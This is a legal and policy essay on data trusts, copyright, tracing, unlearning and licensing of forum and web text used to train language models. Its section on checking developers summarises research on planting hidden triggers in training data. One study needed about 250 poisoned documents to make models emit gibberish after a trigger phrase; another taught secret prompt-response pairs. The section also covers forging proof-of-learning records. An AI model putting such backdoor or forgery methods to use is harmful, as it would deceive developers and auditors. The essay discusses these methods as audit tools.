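Developers can also train on text that other models write. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose training tokens were 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare data mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did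 noticeably worse.

These results suggest that developers still need human writing, but not any particular person's. Rewriting also weakens copyright. The developer has to copy Priya's post to rewrite it, and that may need a licence. But if the new version keeps only her advice about the boiler and none of her wording, she has no copyright claim over it, and the developer could give it to anyone.

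*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) provides the best measurement of how refusing access to text affects a model's performance. It compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without the websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025. Excluding those sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major biomedical publishers reduced performance in biomedicine. Larger models might give different results, but the pattern is plausible because many sites explain how a boiler works and far fewer publish clinical trials.

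At 200 tokens a post, the trust's 10 million posts come to 2 billion tokens, or about 0.006% of a 32-trillion-token corpus. Olmo 3's developers left out two-thirds of the web documents that had passed all their filters, so leaving out one more forum would make little difference to them. If Priya withdrew her 200 posts, the corpus would shrink by one part in 800 million.

The trustees have more bargaining power over new posts. A model trained last year has no data on a boiler fault that members discovered last week, so a chatbot has to fetch the thread when somebody asks about it. Szpunar thinks that fetching a news article can infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot gets round a paywall or other effective barrier, or if its answer copies the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports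 that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly license them to chatbots.

The special right in that case belongs only to press publishers, so the forum's members would have to rely on ordinary copyright, which does not protect the facts in their posts. They would be in the strongest position if the platform agreed to put new threads behind a login and let the trustees decide which developers get access. Even then, developers could decline to pay. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's approach depends on publishers being able to bargain with Google, an ability that no competition authority has found them to have. A forum trust with an income of £150,000 a year is unlikely to bargain better than those publishers.

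### A licence that makes the developer a trustee

If a developer signs a licence and then breaks it, an ordinary licensor can usually claim damages and perhaps get an order to stop. Porcaro suggests a stricter licence, in which the developer receives the dataset as a trustee and the licensor is both settlor and beneficiary. In the forum's case, the existing trustees would take those two roles on behalf of their members.

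Suppose the terms allow the developer to train only models that it will release openly, but the developer trains a closed commercial model on the posts. Under an ordinary contract, the trustees would have to show what they had lost, which may be very little. Under the trust licence, the developer has misused trust property. Porcaro argues that the beneficiary could then, without proving any harm, claim the model and the income from it, or make the developer separate out the data and retrain without it.

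He bases this on American trust law and one working example. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a research group, supplies laboratories with reagents, substances used in chemical experiments. A laboratory that accepts them becomes a trustee and promises not to seek patents on what it does with them. If it obtains a patent anyway, the consortium can claim the patent and open it to everyone. The consortium's members value the arrangement partly because it sets an expectation among scientists, whether or not anyone sues.

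A patent is one identifiable right that a laboratory can transfer. An English court would first ask what property the developer was holding on trust for the forum. The information in the posts could not be that property, so the deed would have to name something else, such as the disks the trustees supplied or a contractual right of access. The deed could also state that the developer will hold on trust any rights it acquires in a model built in breach. Equity has enforced promises about future property since *Holroyd v Marshall* (1862), if the other side has given something in return.

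A clause that transferred a model to the trustees after a breach might fail as a penalty. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a court will not enforce a consequence of breaking a contract that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. The rule can apply to clauses that transfer property as well as those that demand money. A developer would invoke it if the trustees claimed a £100 million model because of a breach involving posts they had licensed for £50,000 a year. A court would be more likely to enforce a clause that required the developer to stop using the model or pay a share of its revenue.

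Getting developers to sign the licence is the greater difficulty. Porcaro acknowledges that a user may be able to get the same information elsewhere, and this is true of nearly everything on a public forum. A developer that can download the posts from an archive will not sign a licence that puts its model at risk just to get a tidier copy. Porcaro thinks the licence could suit communities with sensitive data, such as legal aid organisations. Their records are not on the web, so a researcher who wants them has to accept the terms.

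### Tracing text into a model

Without a clause about future models, the trustees would need a general rule that connects their property to the model. One candidate is tracing, which lets a beneficiary identify an asset that has replaced trust property.

*Foskett v McKeown* (2000) shows how powerful a claim to misused trust money can be. A businessman named Murphy held buyers' money on trust for plots of land in Portugal. He used £20,440 of it to pay two of the five premiums on his life insurance, then killed himself, and the insurer paid out £1 million. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the buyers could have a share of the £1 million in proportion to the premiums paid with their money, rather than just getting the £20,440 back.

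Murphy exchanged the buyers' money for the insurance, but a developer does not give up text by training on it. Training software reads the thread, makes minute changes to the model's weights (the billions of numbers from which it calculates its output) and leaves the file unchanged. The trustees still have their copyrights and the developer still has its copy, so nothing has replaced either.

The trustees might answer that the value of the posts has passed into the weights, but English courts have been unwilling to trace even a physical ingredient into the product made from it. In *Borden v Scottish Timber Products* (1979), a supplier had sold resin on terms that it would remain the owner until the buyer paid. The buyer used the resin to make chipboard. The Court of Appeal held that the supplier could not trace the resin into the boards because the resin no longer existed once they were made.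 Forum posts are a much smaller ingredient of a model than resin is of chipboard.

A developer that had accepted a trust licence would face a more serious claim under the rule against unauthorised profit, which does not depend on tracing. After *FHR* and *Rukhadze*, an English court could treat the developer's profit from misusing trust property as belonging to the beneficiaries. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that it would have built an equally good model without the posts. The court would still have to decide how much of the profit came from the breach. If it divided a profit of £100 million in proportion to tokens, a trust that supplied 2 billion of the 32 trillion tokens would receive £6,250, before deducting any allowance for the developer's computers and staff.

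It is also unclear what owning the model would involve. The weights are probably information rather than property, although the disk that stores them is property. A court could more easily impose a trust on the fees customers have paid to use the model.

### Whether the model contains the text

Copyright offers a simpler argument, which needs neither a trust licence nor tracing. If a model contains a copy of Priya's post, anyone who makes or copies the model may infringe her copyright. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), it is reasonable to argue that a model can itself be a copy, because models sometimes memorise their training text.

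A court in Munich accepted that argument in November 2025. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and that users were responsible for the outputs they requested. The court rejected both arguments and held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model. It also held that memorising a song is not analysis, so the EU text and data mining exception did not cover the copies.

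The Munich decision is easier to reconcile with *Getty* than it first appears, because both courts asked whether the work was in the model but had different evidence. The Munich judges could see the model output the lyrics, whereas Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs. An English judge with evidence like GEMA's might decide that a language model is an infringing copy, depending on what the Court of Appeal says.

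Few forum posts would pass that test. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of the first Harry Potter book, but that the models they tested had not memorised most books. Famous texts appear on the web many times, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely. A forum thread may appear only once, especially after a developer has removed near-copies.

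Language models do not have the capacity to memorise most of their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, could memorise about 14 gigabytes. Its 5.93 trillion training tokens are roughly 24,000 gigabytes of text. Memorising Priya's post would take up capacity that the model could use for something else, and she would have to show that the model had memorised it.

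### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. Porcaro cites its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their pictures when they closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete the photographs and any face recognition models it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over data from a weight-loss app that children had used without their parents' consent.

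These settlements show that deletion is a workable remedy, but they are of limited use to a forum trust. Both companies had dealt directly with the people whose data they used, and their models were far cheaper to replace than a large language model. The FTC also chooses its own cases, so nobody can demand such an order. Porcaro sees the trust licence as a way to give private parties the same remedy.

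European data protection regulators may have similar powers. In December 2024 their joint board advised that a regulator could order a developer that had unlawfully trained a model on personal data to erase the dataset or even the model. Erasure would be more useful to the nurse than to the members who want fees, but a regulator must act proportionately and would probably try a milder measure first.

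An English court can order the destruction of infringing copies, but must consider whether other remedies would compensate the owner adequately. If the infringing copies were a few posts in a model with millions of users, a judge would almost certainly award money instead.

### Taking the text out again

The trustees might instead ask the developer to remove only the influence of the posts and keep the rest of the model. The only certain way to do this is to retrain the model without the posts, at close to the original cost. Researchers have therefore tried to develop "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text.

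*MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models that had learned Harry Potter books or news articles. Most could stop a model from reproducing the text word for word, but all except one left clear statistical signs of the removed text, and the methods tended to damage the model's other abilities. They also worked badly when removal requests came one after another, as they would from a trust whose members left at different times.

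Text that a model has been made to unlearn may also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues stored the weights of such models less precisely, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before this step, and 83% after the precision was reduced to four bits. The unlearning methods had apparently hidden much of the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer could therefore pass the trustees' test and then release a compressed version that recited the posts.

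A better solution is to keep the text separate from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi et al., 2025) describes a model made of modules, each of which a different data owner can train on its own text. Anyone running the model can switch off a module, and its text then has no influence on the output. Adding such modules to a model trained on public data improved its average performance by 41%. A trust licence could require the developer to use the posts only in a removable module. The trustees could then ask a court to order that module's removal, which would leave the rest of the model intact. The members would have to agree to this arrangement before training, and a developer that wanted the posts only as a tiny part of a general mixture would have little reason to build a module for them.

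### Buyers who did not know

A beneficiary can lose a claim to trust property when somebody else buys the property. Under a rule English courts applied in *Pilcher v Rawlins* (1872), a person who pays for legal title to trust property, in good faith and without notice of the trust, takes it free of the trust. If a developer bound by a trust licence sold the trustees' disks to a dataset company that knew nothing about the licence, the trustees could not get the disks back, but they could still sue the developer and claim the sale price.

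Someone who receives trust property as a gift does not have this protection, but a person who downloads an open model for free has not received the copy the developer held on trust. The download creates a new file on the recipient's own machine, as when a crawler copies a page, so the trustees have nothing to recover. A trust over the developer's own copy is therefore worth very little once the developer has released the model openly.

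Customers who pay to send questions to a model are safer still, because they receive only answers and have no reason to ask which licences the developer signed. A company that buys the whole model would be more exposed, because its lawyers would normally check where the training data came from. The trustees could strengthen their position by publishing the terms of each trust licence and putting a notice in every file they supply.

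Copyright is stronger here because a dataset company that copies the posts infringes the trustees' copyright even if it bought the posts honestly. However, the company does not have to pay damages if it had no reason to believe that the posts were in copyright. Trustees should therefore use a trust licence in addition to an ordinary copyright licence, not in place of it.

### Claims for thousands of people

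The members also have data protection rights, but English law makes these difficult to enforce for a large group. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users, alleging that it had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012 to sell advertising. He sought the same sum for each user and suggested £750, or £3 billion in total.

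In Lloyd v Google, Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of iPhone users through a procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the same interest without their having to sign up. The UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the claim. Lord Leggatt held that the Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation only for financial loss or distress, not for losing control of data. Each user would have had to show how Google had used their data and what harm it had done, so the court could not award them all the same sum.

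Lloyd had also argued that Google should pay what users could reasonably have charged for permission. Courts award damages on that basis when someone uses another person's land or copyright without permission, but Lord Leggatt held that the 1998 Act did not provide for them.

The Act has since been replaced, and the Court of Appeal has made individual claims somewhat easier. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), it held that police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses did not have to show serious harm, and that a well-founded fear of misuse could be enough. But each officer still had to prove their own fear, and a forum member whose public posts had entered a corpus would struggle to prove anything comparable.

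Lord Leggatt suggested a claim in two stages. A representative could first ask the court to declare that the company had broken the law, and individuals could then each claim compensation. Commercial funders dislike this because the first stage produces no money. The forum trust could pay for the first stage out of licence fees if its deed allowed, with Priya as the representative. However, three years of fees might not cover the cost of fighting a large developer.

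A trust removes much of the difficulty of bringing copyright claims for many owners at once. In January 2025, at an earlier stage of *Getty*, the judge refused to let a photography company represent more than 50,000 owners who had licensed their pictures exclusively to Getty. This was partly because nobody could say who belonged to the group until the court had decided whose pictures Stability had used. Trustees who own 50,000 people's copyrights can sue in their own names, as one set of claimants. They can ask for a reasonable licence fee without proving what each member lost.

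The trustees would still have to show that the developer copied the posts in Britain. If they could, the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court would hear a claim for up to £500,000. For a trial on liability, it normally limits what the loser must pay towards the winner's costs to £60,000. If damages were based on the price of an ordinary licence, six years of copying would be worth £300,000, or £6 per member, before the trust paid its lawyers.

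## A national trust created by law

A voluntary trust can license only its members' text, which will usually be a tiny part of a training corpus. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would begin with the whole public web. This plan is the most direct so far for a trust over training data.

### What the national trust would do

Chan and colleagues call the web's articles, forum posts, artworks and software a "digital commons", which everybody helps to build and a few companies profit from. They fear that people will contribute less if chatbots answer the questions that used to bring readers to their sites, and that models trained on people's work will put those people out of a job. One person who withholds her text has no bargaining power, but a body that controlled access to nearly all the text might have a lot.

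The trust would be a public body in a country with a large AI industry, such as Britain or the United States. Its staff would scrape the web continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and clean and document what they collected. They would also gather the ratings and sample answers that developers pay people to produce. Commercial developers would pay for access with a share of the revenue from their models. The trustees could attach other conditions, such as outside audits.

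Some useful text, such as email, is not on the public web. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could choose to transfer their data to the trust from companies such as Google, or the government could require the companies to hand it over. They accept that compulsory transfer may look radical, but think public control through a trust would be much better than unaccountable private control. Chan and Bradley's blog post *Reclaiming the digital commons* (2023) proposes adding material from the BBC and the British Library.

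The royalties would go into funds for people who contribute to the commons or lose work to AI. For example, a royalty on image models could pay for grants to artists, much as Canada shares out a levy on cassettes and CDs. The blog post also suggests a "Digital Commons Dividend" for the public. Under the proposal, the rate would be negotiated. A 2% royalty on £10 billion of revenue would raise £200 million a year, a large sum for arts grants but only about £3 for each person in the UK.

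### Three checks on developers

The trust would have little influence over a developer that also secretly trained on text it had scraped itself. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping would be infeasible and would harm research and archiving. They therefore assume that a developer has promised to train only on the trust's data, and propose three ways to check whether it has kept that promise.

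The first test uses hidden signatures. The trust's engineers would plant secret pairs of phrases in the data, so that a model trained on it would respond to "the kettle in Leominster", say, with "violet anchor seven". The developer must not be able to find the pairs, and the model must learn them even after a single pass through the data. Models trained on other data must rarely give the same response, and the planted text must not make the model noticeably worse. According to the paper, it is unclear whether any method meets all these requirements. A developer could also pass the test while breaking its promise, by training on its own data as well as the trust's.

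The second check, proof-of-learning, deals with that problem. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between saves. An inspector first checks that the starting weights are random, because a developer might otherwise begin with a model it had already trained on other text. The inspector then repeats the training between some of the saved versions and compares the results. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original training. When Chan and colleagues wrote, nobody had a way to choose which parts to repeat that guaranteed forged records would be detected. Developers might also refuse to show an inspector their weights.

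The third check is meant to ensure that customers get the model the inspector approved. The trust could give the developer's cloud company a hash, a short code calculated from the approved weights, and the cloud company would refuse to run any model with a different hash. If the developer uses its own computers, the inspector could send unusual secret prompts to the approved model and the public one, and compare the probabilities the two models give to possible next words. But the authors concede that the trust can do very little if nobody outside the developer has the final weights. Developers also update their models often, and each update would need checking.

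### How reliable the checks have become

Hidden signatures now look more practical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. A national trust might therefore need to plant only a few hundred documents to put a signature in even a huge corpus.

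A developer could easily filter out gibberish, but subtler methods exist. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues taught small language models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. They altered less than 0.005% of the tokens and found no loss of performance on standard tests. Such signatures may not survive a large developer's filtering and rewriting.

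Proof-of-learning has had more trouble. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed that training records could be forged with little computation, and argued that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) made forgery harder with a test based on the way a model briefly memorizes text it has just been trained on. An inspector can test whether each saved version of the model has memorized the text that the developer says it was just trained on. The paper's checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning, but an inspector would still struggle to detect a small amount of unreported text.

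Cryptography could let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image model with 10 million parameters, but each training step took 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

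The third check could use the method from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the originals and found that 11 gave measurably different outputs. The method can detect a substitution, but a difference may only mean that a company changed the model to make it cheaper to run. The test also requires a copy of the approved model or its outputs.

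Trustees could not yet use any of the three checks to police a large developer without its cooperation. In an English civil case, however, they would have to show only that a breach was more likely than not, which does not require mathematical proof. They could use a missing signature together with internal emails, purchase records and evidence from former employees. A licence that required developers to keep detailed training records would make such a case easier to prove.

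Developers would also need a reason to sign up. Chan and colleagues suggest a legal requirement for commercial models, or a label like the Fair Trade mark for companies that join voluntarily. Developers might also join to avoid collecting data themselves and to get permission to use text that they could not otherwise use lawfully.

### The rights the trust would lack

Chan and colleagues say that the trust must obey copyright law when it scrapes the web. They also want it to license text that carries no open licence, which includes most of Common Crawl. Under current English law, it could rarely do both. If its staff copied the forum thread in Britain to supply it to commercial developers, they would probably infringe the copyright of several contributors and the newspaper. They also could not give a developer permission that they did not have. In a shorter workshop paper, Chan and colleagues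 acknowledge that somebody still has to work out a legal framework.

Parliament could supply the missing rights in several ways.

| What Parliament could create | Who would own the copyright? | Could an author refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| An exception that lets the trust copy text and supply it for training | The author | No |
| A compulsory licence with payment | The author | No |
| A licence that applies unless the author opts out | The author | Yes, if she hears about it in time |
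| A transfer of the right to control training | The trust for training, the author for everything else | No |

Only the last option would make part of the authors' copyright trust property. Under the others, the trustees would have a statutory permission or a power to license, and a public agency could use either just as well. The trustees could still hold the royalties on trust. The third option resembles extended collective licensing, in which a body that represents many authors also licenses the work of non-members.

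The transfer would let the trustees sue developers that copied text without a licence, which would greatly increase their bargaining power. It would also take the most from authors, including those who want nobody to train on their work. Parliament would have to define training in the Act, because it is doubtful whether current law lets anyone transfer the right to copy for that purpose alone.

### Enrolment by default

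Delacroix and Lawrence consider a milder option than compulsory transfer. People who had not chosen a data trust would join a publicly funded one by default, perhaps one that dealt with local needs. The trust would have to remind them often that they could join another, and make leaving very easy. Its terms would also be reviewed regularly to see whether they suited its members. They compare this to default pensions, because in both cases people understand the long-term risks too poorly to make an informed choice. They warn that such a paternalistic policy calls for great caution.

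British employers have had to enrol most of their workers in a pension since 2012, and roughly nine in ten stay in. But an employer knows who its workers are and can write to them, and the savings belong to each worker. Nobody has a list of web authors, so the trust would enrol some people it couldn't send a reminder to, such as someone known only by a username and an email address that no longer works.

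Opting out would also achieve less than it does with a pension. A worker who opts out within a month gets her contributions back, but an author who opts out after a developer has trained on her posts cannot easily remove them from the model. A default trust for text should therefore wait some months after contacting people before it licenses anything. Data protection law does not treat silence as consent, so a trust that enrolled people by default would also need another legal basis for using the nurse's name.

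With only one national trust, members who disliked its terms could not switch to another. It would have to please novelists who want high fees, researchers who want free access and people who object to all training.

### Taking rights from people who object

The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, including copyright. A state may take them in the public interest, but it must normally pay reasonable compensation. Grants to artists would not compensate Priya for her forum posts. The trust could address this by paying authors who filed a claim and putting the rest of the money into the funds. Priya's share might be less than the cost of paying her, but a novelist's could be worth claiming. English courts could not strike down an Act that took copyright without compensation, though they could declare it incompatible with the Convention.

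France has tried something similar for old books. A 2012 law let a collecting society authorise digital editions of twentieth-century French books that were no longer on sale, unless the author objected within six months of the book's appearance in a public database. When two authors challenged the scheme, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Soulier and Doke* (2016) that it broke EU copyright law because nothing ensured that each author heard about it. Parliament is no longer bound by EU law, but the case shows how hard it is to treat silence as consent even for books, whose authors are much easier to find than forum members.

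The strongest argument for making the trust compulsory is that a voluntary one would probably stay too small to bargain. If authors could leave whenever they liked, those with the most valuable text would have good reason to make their own deals. But that argument supports a compulsory licence with payment as much as it supports a transfer of copyright. The licence would take less from authors, who could still sue developers that did not pay.

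### Foreign authors

Parliament can change only British copyright law. If it transferred an American author's British rights to the trust, she would keep her rights everywhere else. The trustees could license copying in Britain, but a developer that trained in Singapore would not need their licence. Parliament could instead make the trust's approval a condition of selling a model in Britain, wherever the developer trained it. Developers would then have to decide whether selling there was worth the royalty.

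The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, also limits what Britain can do to foreign authors. It bars member countries from making protection depend on formalities, and an author could argue that having to file an opt-out is one. Exceptions to the right to control copying must pass a three-step test: they must be limited to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Payment helps with the third step but does much less for the first two, especially now that publishers sell licences for training and can argue that this is normal exploitation.

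The Berne Convention gives countries more freedom over domestic works than foreign ones. Parliament could therefore limit the transfer to British works, but the trust would then lose much of the English-language web. It would also have to find out where each post came from, which may be impossible when the author used a pseudonym.

Governments enforce these treaties against each other through the World Trade Organization, which has adopted a similar test. In 2000 one of its panels found that the United States had broken the rules by letting many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The United States kept its law and paid $3.3 million to cover three years. Britain might face a similar complaint, and the payment could be far larger for a scheme that covered most of the web.

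### A trust or a political duty

Chan and colleagues want a board that represents different parts of society and reports to the legislature, but they leave the rest of the trust's governance for later. Unlike a private deed, a statute could make the whole population beneficiaries. Legislators would still have to specify whether any beneficiary could take the trustees to court, because English judges do not assume that a government's "trust" is enforceable in court.

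The leading case, *Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)* (1977), is uncomfortably similar to the proposal. Banaba, a small Pacific island, was rich in phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. According to The Law Reports, a 1928 law let the colonial authorities acquire the islanders' land for mining. An official leased land to mining commissioners, and the law required the royalties to be held "in trust" for the islanders. The islanders later argued that the Crown had been their trustee and had broken its duties, partly by letting the royalty be set too low.

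The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, visited the island and heard the case for 206 days. Frame (2017) recounts in *Fiduciary duty* that he sympathised with the islanders but rejected their claim that the Crown was their trustee. If an ordinary person holds money for others, a trust is a natural explanation. But the Crown might hold money for people simply because it governs them, so a court must examine the words and circumstances more carefully before finding a trust. The judge distinguished an enforceable trust from a political duty that the government must carry out as it thinks best.

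English courts still rely on *Tito*. In *Lysongo v The Foreign And Commonwealth Office & Anor* (2018), a claimant argued before the High Court of Justice that Britain had been a trustee for the people of the British Southern Cameroons, which it had administered under the United Nations trusteeship system. The judge cited *Tito* and replied that "trusteeship" in the UN documents did not mean a trust in English law.

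New Zealand's judges have been more willing to enforce such promises. In 1839 the New Zealand Company bought land around Nelson from its Māori owners and promised to reserve a tenth of it for them. The Crown took over the promise but never set aside the 10,000 acres of rural land the owners were due. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2017) held that the Crown had owed them duties that a court could enforce. Justice Susan Glazebrook accepted that the arrangement could be called a "political compact" but said it had still created true trust obligations.

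The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *New Zealand Supreme Court Recognises Fiduciary Duties To Enforce Collective Indigenous Rights* describes the leading judgments as disapproving of *Tito*, although the Crown did not rely on that case's "political trust" doctrine in the appeal. The court preferred *Guerin v The Queen* (1984), in which Canadian officials had leased an Indigenous community's land to a golf club on worse terms than the community had agreed to. Frame explains that this approach protects people who had a legal interest in something before the government took control of it. It is unlikely to apply to the general running of social services.

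If an English court followed that approach, Priya would have a good argument, because she owned her copyright before Parliament transferred it. A translator who had lost work to AI and hoped for a grant would have a much weaker argument. The court might therefore protect authors but not the wider public that Chan and colleagues most want to help. The Australian judge Paul Finn takes a broader view in *Public Trusts, Public Fiduciaries*, describing the relationship between the state and the people as society's most fundamental fiduciary relationship. English courts have not turned that idea into a general right to sue the government as a trustee.

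Parliament can make a body a trustee by saying so clearly in a statute. According to vLex's *The Law Society v Kpmg Peat Marwick*, the Solicitors Act 1974 made the Law Society trustee of a fund for purposes that included helping victims of dishonest solicitors. In *Swain v The Law Society* (1983), which concerned the same Act, solicitors claimed that the Society had to account to them for commission from their compulsory insurance scheme. The House of Lords disagreed because the Society had arranged the scheme in its public capacity, not as their trustee.

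An Act for a national data trust should specify who can sue, who can see the accounts, and whether trustees must repay losses. Without those terms, someone who objects to a licence might have to rely on judicial review, in which a court can cancel an unlawful or irrational decision. The court would not usually award compensation or decide whether the price was too low.

### Huq's public trust

In *The Public Trust in Data*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq answers the question of enforcement more fully. He starts from an American doctrine under which the state owns some resources, such as tidal waters, for the public. In the leading case, Illinois gave a railway company more than 1,000 acres of the lake bed off Chicago in 1869 and took it back four years later. The US Supreme Court ruled for the state in 1892 because the legislature had no right to give away such a resource.

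Huq would let cities and states declare themselves the legal owners of personal data their residents generate. The data would stay on companies' computers, so officials would get no new access to it. Companies would pay fees to use it, and the law could forbid some uses, such as training face recognition systems. An official data trustee could demand accounts, ask for injunctions and recover misused data. Individuals could also sue, and judges would look closely at the reasons for any licence.

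This plan would suit a city's taxi records better than a training corpus, because the thread's 12 contributors might live in 12 different cities, and each city would have a claim to only a few posts. Huq also argues that nobody could object that they had lost property, because individuals do not own their personal data. That may be true of the nurse's name, but Priya owns the copyright in her posts. English law recognises public rights to fish and sail in tidal waters, but it has no general public trust doctrine like the American one, so Parliament would have to create one.

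### Capture by industry or government

A trust that controlled most training text would be very valuable to the companies it was meant to regulate. Chan and colleagues see a risk that developers would lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off individuals who hold data. They propose strict rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of the board's funding and regular reviews by independent organisations. These measures would help prevent improper payments to trustees, but the board would still need advice from people who understand large models, many of whom work for developers or hope to.

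The government might also misuse the trust. The paper describes how ministers might press it to supply private data for an intelligence agency's model, or to remove politically inconvenient facts from the training text. If every commercial developer had to use the same corpus, one such decision would affect all their models. The paper suggests making the trust as independent as a central bank. But a central bank usually has a fairly clear target, such as 2% inflation. A data trust would have to weigh artists' incomes, privacy, safety and unemployment, which would make it easier to disguise a political decision as a reasonable compromise.

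They also suggest that the trust keep some of its royalties so that it would not depend on government money. It would then depend on developers' revenue, and trustees who needed that income to pay their staff might hesitate to refuse a profitable licence, even for a model that put many people out of work. A budget fixed by Parliament for ten years at a time would reduce the pressure from both government and developers.

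Huq's plan to leave data with companies would protect people's emails from the government better than a single national store would. The trustees could hold the rights to text without keeping a copy of it. But they would then have to give up the hidden signatures, because they can plant those only in text they supply.

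## Collecting societies, co-operatives and the data trusts tried so far

No country has set up a national trust for training text. Researchers and companies have tried smaller projects called "data trusts", but none seems to have become a true trust, and none covered training text. Organisations that license text and speech for AI mostly use ordinary contracts and licences.

### The pilots

The Open Data Institute's three pilots ran from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. According to Pinsent Masons, they covered food waste, video and audio of wildlife, and city data from Greenwich in London, such as energy use and parking spaces. The food waste pilot spent three months designing legal structures that could work in other countries, according to the institute. All three pilots ended with reports, and none set up a trust or took charge of any data. The wildlife pilot came closest to a training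 corpus, because conservationists hoped to use photographs to train software that recognises smuggled animals.

The best-known plan for a data trust was in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a waterfront district full of sensors. Sidewalk Labs' 1,500-page proposal of June 2019 included a "civic data trust", according to the Centre for Free Expression (2019). The trust would have controlled the collection and sharing of "urban data", which Scassa describes as a novel category. National Magazine's *Designing data trusts* calls it "a trust in name only". A non-profit would have written a charter and signed contracts with anyone who wanted to collect data in the district. Passers-by would have seen signs about the sensors but would not have been beneficiaries with a right to sue.

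Sidewalk later agreed to let a government body manage the data instead, and cut its plan from 190 acres to 12, as The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto* reported. It abandoned the project in May 2020, before the trust held any data. Its chief executive blamed economic uncertainty caused by the pandemic, according to The Conversation's *Sidewalk Labs' smart-city plans for Toronto are dead. What's next?* *Lessons from Sidewalk Toronto* (Botero Arcila, 2025) also lists a lawsuit by a civil liberties group as a cause.

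The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, tried to put their proposal into practice. It announced its first pilots in 2022 (University of Cambridge, *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, 2023). One was in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, where organisers planned to ask residents how data could help with matters such as health and the environment (Gardner, 2022). Another, Born in Scotland, concerned a study that follows children from birth. The University of Warwick says its part in that pilot was to explore how to put the ideas behind data trusts into practice.

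The third pilot concerned family doctors' records. In 2021 the government had postponed a plan to collect these records across England after more than a million people opted out of data sharing. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues were still considering the case for a charitable trust in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (2025). None of the three pilots appears to have placed anyone's rights with trustees.

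These projects are weak evidence against the trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed, because none of them tested such a trust. They do suggest that a data trust is slow to set up, even with funding, willing institutions and data already collected in one place.

### Britain's collective licence for generative AI

A collecting society licenses many authors' copyrights together and shares out the fees. British societies represented over 600,000 right holders in 2024–25 and paid them more than £2.5 billion, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

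The Copyright Licensing Agency, a collecting society, licenses schools and businesses to copy from books and magazines. In April 2025 the societies for publishers and authors agreed that it should develop a licence for generative AI, as ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) reports. The agency's *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence* gave a launch date of the third quarter of 2025, but the scheme did not open to publishers until March 2026.

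Publishers choose which works to include and how developers may use them, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. Publishers can allow training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) or retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up text to answer a question. Developers pay a fee to access the works in an online store.

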